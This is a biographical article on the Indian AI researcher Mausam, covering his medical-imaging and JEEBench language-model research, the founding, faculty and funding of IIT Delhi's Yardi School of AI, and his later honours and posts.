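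For *DeGPR* (2023), Tyagi, Mohapatra and colleagues, including Mausam and three AIIMS doctors, assembled 55 biopsy images with about 8,600 labelled cells. That is very little data for training a neural network, so they again added expert knowledge. Pathologists know that the lymphocytes are smaller and stain darker than the other cell type. During training, the software measures how much the two types differ in average size and darkness, both in the network's predictions and in the labelled images, and penalises any mismatch. A second network learns further differences from the images.

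With a standard detector called YOLOv5, the average error in counting lymphocytes fell from 9.0 to 5.8 cells per image, which is enough to change a diagnosis. An average image has about 38 lymphocytes and 119 epithelial cells, a ratio of 32 per 100. Missing nine lymphocytes lowers the ratio to 24, below the threshold, whereas missing six leaves it at 27. The F-score for identifying coeliac disease rose from 0.774 to 0.902.

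The doctors' two hints, size and darkness, produced nearly all of the improvement in lymphocyte counts; using them alone reduced the error to 5.8. The main weakness is the small dataset. Each round of testing used only 11 images, so the diagnostic scores could be quite different in another hospital.

### Language models and the IIT entrance exam

By 2023 large language models could do many of the tasks for which Mausam's group had built separate systems. He and two students tested them on JEE Advanced, the IIT entrance exam, which had got him into IIT Delhi. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) introduced JEEBench, a set of 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the 2016–2023 exam papers, excluding problems with diagrams. By the time the paper appeared, Singh had moved to the University of California, Berkeley, much like the graduates Mausam had described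 in 2019.

Random guessing scored 10.5%, GPT-3 scored 12.2%, and GPT-4, the best model of the time, scored 30.9%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score to 35.0%, and taking the most common of eight such answers raised it to 38.9%.

The researchers read GPT-4's reasoning on 100 problems and noted the first mistake, if any, in each. In 34 cases it failed to find the right concept, in 30 it made an error in algebra or arithmetic, and in 15 it had the right concept but applied it wrongly. It misread one problem and solved 20 perfectly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its 80 flawed solutions, it found no error in 46 and correctly fixed two.

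The exam also tests judgement about when to answer. On a question with one correct option, a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1. Someone who is right with probability p can expect 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 marks, so answering is worthwhile if p is above one quarter. When Arora and colleagues told GPT-4 the marking scheme and let it skip questions, its score on the multiple-choice problems fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074 marks.

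They then made the decision outside the model, by asking each question eight times and treating the share of answers that included an option as the model's confidence in it. This is close to Mausam's crowdsourcing work, but with repeated samples from one model instead of answers from many unreliable workers. The gain was small, from 69 marks to 72 on the test questions. On the 2023 paper, which was too new for GPT-4 to have memorised, the method's projected score was 77 marks out of 360, which would have put GPT-4 between the top 10% and the top 20% of candidates. The projection assumes the questions with diagrams were no harder than the rest.

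JEEBench is now mostly of historical interest. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed1.6-Thinking, given images of the questions, would both have placed in India's top 10 on JEE Advanced. Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank* reports that Gemini beat every human candidate.

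Scores were lower on *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), a bilingual test for models that can read images, where the leading models got 73–80% on the 2025 questions and open models got 9–51%. None of these scores are on the original 515 problems, but the questions come from the same exam, so the 2023 result is almost certainly out of date. PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, has trained a model for such exams. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Aryabhata 2* that the model outperformed the open model it was built on while producing up to 64% less text.

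Arora and colleagues had suggested combining GPT with mathematical logic to deal with its errors, and Mausam has since moved in that direction. Mausam's homepage lists "Symbolic AI with large language models" first among topics for prospective PhD students. This is a form of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or search.

### How his forecast fared

At the time of the 2019 interview, Google could already answer simple factual questions, but Mausam said it could not list all the sports teams based in Arizona. He thought this was probably a deliberate choice, because the research had not yet reached 98–99% accuracy. He expected question answering to improve a great deal within five to ten years.

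He was right, and if anything too cautious. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts with PhDs wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. GPT-4 scored 39% on it in November 2023, below the experts' 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to *FrontierScience* (2026). That is still short of 98–99%, but the questions are far harder than the one about Arizona. In his forecast, Mausam had talked about systems that extract, store and look up facts. The progress came mainly from large language models, which he did not mention.

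### Teaching and public advice

Mausam received a Teaching Excellence Award in January 2015 for the AI course he had taught the previous spring. He also teaches an undergraduate AI course on NPTEL, a public platform for university courses in India. By his own count, about 40,000 students take it each year.

He has also advised startups, including a dating service, a company that analysed tweets, a medicine seller that wanted to understand disease patterns and a firm that built software to read résumés. He told Jayadevan that startups often have a single data scientist and turn to a professor when that person gets stuck.

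His first public appearance was a television debate in September 2014, in which he defended AI on the business channel NDTV Profit. In October 2018 he took part in a panel on AI organised by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. The audience included the prime minister, the council of ministers and the heads of state-owned companies. In January 2020 he joined a panel on regulating AI on Rajya Sabha TV, the channel of the upper house of parliament. His homepage is the only source for these appearances, and it does not include his recommendations.

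## Founding head of the School of AI, later honours and present posts

In September 2020 IIT Delhi opened a School of Artificial Intelligence (ScAI) and made Mausam its founding head. He had been a full professor since November 2019, according to *Prof Mausam*, his entry in the Indian researcher directory Vidwan. He ran the School until September 2023 while keeping his post in computer science.

### The case for a separate school

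Before it founded the School of AI, IIT Delhi already ranked first in India for AI publications over the previous ten years on CSRankings, a website that counts papers at selective conferences. In the founding announcement by IIT Delhi (2020), the director, V. Ramgopal Rao, argued for the school on the grounds that India ranked fifth in the world in both AI companies and AI jobs, but lagged in its number of AI researchers and in the quality and quantity of their work.

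The institute also had practical reasons for setting up the school. More than fifty of its professors worked on some aspect of AI, and a school would give them a common name and let them hire as a group. Companies and government bodies would have one place to bring their problems and funding. Rao added that existing degrees were too broad for students to learn any part of AI in depth.

Mausam made a similar case in IIT Delhi's brochure *Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that India had over a sixth of the world's people but ranked thirteenth for AI research and seventeenth for readiness to use AI. Less than 2% of the world's AI PhDs were from India, while Indian industry had more than 100,000 unfilled AI jobs. He thought the country needed more AI professors because they train the engineers and advise startups and the government.

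The brochure gives no source or year for either figure. The one about PhDs could refer to doctorates from Indian universities or to Indians with a doctorate from anywhere. Mausam's own PhD would count only in the second case. The first reading fits his argument better, since he wanted to expand training in India.

The number of vacancies depends heavily on what counts as an AI job. A new doctoral programme could fill very few of them directly. Its effect would come later, if its graduates became professors and taught many more students. The claim that India has a shortage of AI professors is more plausible than either number.

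### Professors from 13 departments

The School began with people IIT Delhi already employed. Under the 2020 plan, it would eventually have core faculty, who would work mainly on AI or its applications and be responsible for building the School. Professors from other departments could take joint appointments, or stay full-time in their own departments and collaborate on research. Mausam expected to hire at least 20 core faculty within ten years.

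The brochure dates from 2022 or 2023, since it lists awards from 2022 and Mausam was still head. By then 48 professors from 13 departments supported the School. Some came from departments that usually hire AI researchers, such as computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics, while others used AI in fields such as atmospheric science, management and civil engineering.

The names add up to 15 joint and 33 associate members, plus four adjunct members from IBM, Google Research, Microsoft Research and the Indian Institute of Science. There is no list of core faculty, so the School seems not to have hired anyone of its own after about two years. Mausam told Srivastava (2022), in *The School of Artificial Intelligence (ScAI)*, that the School had advertised for faculty and was receiving applications.

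IIT Delhi's website dates that interview to November 2022, but Mausam must have given it around March 2021, because the introduction says the School opened "in September last year" and the first question refers to its launch six months earlier. The interview therefore describes the School's plans as they stood before its first large donation.

In the first meetings, Mausam said, five applied research areas "naturally emerged as our strength":

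- **Health care:** predicting diseases from symptoms, reading medical scans automatically, tailoring treatment to the patient and building wearable robots.
- **Industry 4.0:** detecting faults in factories and making manufacturing more efficient.
- **Multilingual AI:** translation, and chatbots that work in several languages.
- **Physically grounded AI:** robots that succeed more often at their tasks and communicate better with people.
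- **Materials:** predicting which glass composition will have a desired property.

The choice of areas reflected the professors' existing work. Three overlapped with Mausam's projects on biopsies, materials papers and languages such as Assamese. By the time of the brochure, the list had grown to 15 subjects, including weather, transport, cybersecurity and ethical AI.

According to the brochure, one group was developing a pocket device with a shirt-mounted camera that warns visually impaired people about potholes, dogs and cows. Another had predicted El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific that affects weather worldwide, a year ahead. Mausam and Krishnan had developed MatSciBERT, a language model for materials science, which had over 50,000 downloads. That is about three times as many as Open IE 5 and 6 combined, though download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a program.

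It is hard to tell how much of this the School made possible. The brochure collects the work of professors who had their own departments, students and grants, and some of that work is older than the School, including Open IE 5, which the brochure lists as a success story. The same problem applies to the 34 sponsored projects, which range from assigning drivers for the food-delivery company Swiggy to designing glass that can hold nuclear waste. The School's own contribution is clearest in projects that paired AI researchers with specialists in other fields. According to IIT Delhi, several such projects had recently begun, and the School offered internal grants to encourage more.

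### The degree programmes

The School started with a PhD programme and planned to admit its first students in January 2021, four months after its founding. Mausam then proposed a Master of Technology (MTech) in Machine Intelligence and Data Science. He told Srivastava that it could start in July 2021 if the institute approved it. It launched a year later, in July 2022, according to Analytics India Magazine. The School was also running a research master's degree by the time of the brochure.

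Companies sponsor the MTech, and each student works on a problem that matters to industry. A professor and a researcher from the sponsoring company jointly supervise the project. Students also take courses in deep learning, data science, the underlying mathematics, and applied subjects such as computer vision. Anyone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering could apply, according to OpenGov Asia's *The Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi Unveils MTech in Machine Intelligence*.

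Mausam wanted the PhD to be at least as open. He said applicants could come from any field, not just computer or electrical engineering, as long as they knew the fundamentals, even if they had taught themselves. The brochure's invitation is somewhat narrower, covering "all engineering students". Either rule would admit a materials or civil engineer who wanted to use AI, which suited a school with many applied projects.

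The School also offers short courses for working professionals. IIT Delhi's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a training programme for industry, with versions tailored to particular companies and government bodies.

### Paying for it

Arun Duggal, a former student of the institute, provided Rs 2 crore (20 million rupees) to get the School started, and Google gave seed money. In early 2021 Mausam was looking for much more, both from a major donor the School could be named after and from companies that would commit for at least four or five years. He thought the companies might use their corporate social responsibility budgets, which Indian law requires of large firms.

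That November he found the donor, Anant Yardi, who graduated from IIT Delhi in 1968 and founded Yardi Systems, an American company that makes property management software. Kaushik (2021) reported in *IIT Delhi alumnus Anant Yardi to gift USD 10 million to institute* that the US$10 million gift was worth about Rs 75 crore. The School took Yardi's name.

Rao called Yardi's gift the largest from an alumnus since the institute began asking former students for money, according to The Hindu's *IIT Delhi alumnus gifts $10 million to alma mater*. ThePrint's *US-based software entrepreneur Anant Yardi donates $10 million to alma mater* reported that alumni had given just over Rs 109 crore in total in the three financial years to 2020–21. The gift equalled about two years of donations at that rate.

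Mausam told the press that the money would help attract the best researchers and faculty from around the world. According to the brochure, the money paid for conference travel, publication fees, student fellowships and internal research grants. These are ordinary expenses for a well-funded university, but Mausam had complained in 2019 about having to piece together small grants from many sources.

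The largest sum came from the government's National Supercomputing Mission, which granted Rs 120 crore (about US$16 million at the exchange rate of Yardi's gift) for an AI computing cluster. In the early 2021 interview, Mausam had mentioned a recent proposal for an AI supercomputer, which probably led to this grant.

The plan was for 50 Nvidia DGX A100 machines with eight graphics processors each, or 400 in total. Each machine was rated at 5 "AI petaflops", for a total of 250 across the cluster. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and "AI" means the rating uses the lower numerical precision that neural networks can tolerate. The cluster was still in preparation when the brochure came out.

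### The School since 2023

Mausam's term as head ended in September 2023, though older pages such as the brochure still list him as head. The present head is Chetan Arora, a computer vision researcher who was one of the 15 joint faculty members in the brochure. IIT Delhi appointed him from 1 September 2026 until 31 August 2028, according to *IIT Delhi appoints new physics dept head, deans amid protests* (Gupta, 2026).

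In March 2026 the School had over 40 faculty members from multiple departments, according to IIT Delhi (2026). That is about the same size as before. The figure does not separate core faculty from professors based elsewhere, so it does not show how close the School is to the 20 core faculty Mausam hoped for by 2030.

The School still appears to prioritise recruitment. Rajiv Khemani, a computer science graduate of 1988, has committed US$500,000 to it, partly for a chair meant to attract new faculty. According to IIT Delhi's *Rajiv Khemani Chair for School of AI*, candidates must be under 45 and have joined the School within the last six years.

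Yardi pledged another Rs 75 crore in March 2026, doubling his total to Rs 150 crore. The School will receive "a significant portion" of the new pledge, and the rest will help pay for student hostels and an academic building, according to IIT Delhi Endowment Fund's *Alumni Newsletter* (2026). The headline of The Week's *IIT Delhi alumnus Anant Yardi pledges Rs 75 crore to alma mater* presents the pledge only as support for AI research. The institute did not publish the split, so the Rs 150 crore total overstates what Yardi has given to AI by an unknown amount.

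In November 2026 the School agreed a four-year partnership with Walmart Global Tech, the retailer's technology arm, worth about Rs 9 crore. It covers research, teaching and training for skilled workers, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The partnership is close to the long-term commitment Mausam had wanted from companies in 2021, but it came three years after he stepped down, and others deserve the credit for it and for Yardi's second pledge.

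### Service to the field

AAAI made Mausam a Senior Member in January 2015, and in June 2016 its members elected him to a three-year term on the executive council. In July 2016 he gave a talk in the early-career track of IJCAI, a leading AI conference, and shared a best paper award at a workshop on statistical relational AI for *Contextual Symmetries in Probabilistic Graphical Models*. These details come from his homepage.

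In June 2017 he was a programme co-chair of ICAPS in Pittsburgh, the planning conference that had given his thesis an honourable mention nine years earlier. Programme chairs organise the peer review and make the final decisions on which papers to accept.

He did the same job with Kevin Leyton-Brown for AAAI 2021, a much larger conference that covers all of AI. It took place in February 2021, so most of the reviewing happened while Mausam was also setting up the School.

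He later became an editor-in-chief at ACL Rolling Review, probably in early 2022, judging by the order of the news on his homepage. Conferences on language technology share this reviewing system. Once a paper has been reviewed, its authors can submit it to a conference with the reviews, so a rejected paper need not start again with new reviewers.

### The AAAI and INAE fellowships

AAAI elected Mausam a Fellow in 2024 and inducted him at a dinner during that year's conference. The society gives the title for significant, sustained contributions to AI. By his own account, it chose him for his work on language processing, planning and human computation, and for his leadership in AI. Human computation includes his crowdsourcing research, so these areas cover the first two decades of his career. IIT Delhi's *Newsletter April 2024* (2024) also announced the fellowship.

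Mausam told AIhub that he was "the first AAAI Fellow working out of India". He is the only source for this claim, which excludes Indian researchers who built their careers abroad. He said he was very satisfied to have developed a strong research career in his own country.

The title comes with few duties, but he was looking forward to one, a programme in which Fellows take students to lunch at the conference. He said that undergraduates are used to questions with one right answer "at the back of the book", and that many feel like impostors when they start research. He wanted to tell them that successful researchers had often felt the same way, and some still did.

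The Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE) elected him a Fellow, effective 1 November 2024. He was one of nine people in that year's section for computer engineering and information technology, according to INAE. The academy elects business leaders as well as researchers, and the nine included Shantanu Narayen, the head of Adobe, and Bhavish Aggarwal, co-founder of the taxi-booking company Ola.

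The academic search service ArnetMiner ranked Mausam 56th among the most influential researchers in language processing for 2010–2020, and 64th in AI. He wrote on his homepage that he was not sure he deserved to be on the list.

### Present posts

Mausam is still a professor of computer science at IIT Delhi, where he holds the Jai Gupta Chair. His homepage also lists him as associate faculty of the Yardi School. The brochure listed him as joint faculty, so his formal tie to the School has probably loosened since he stepped down as head. He also remains an affiliate professor at the University of Washington.
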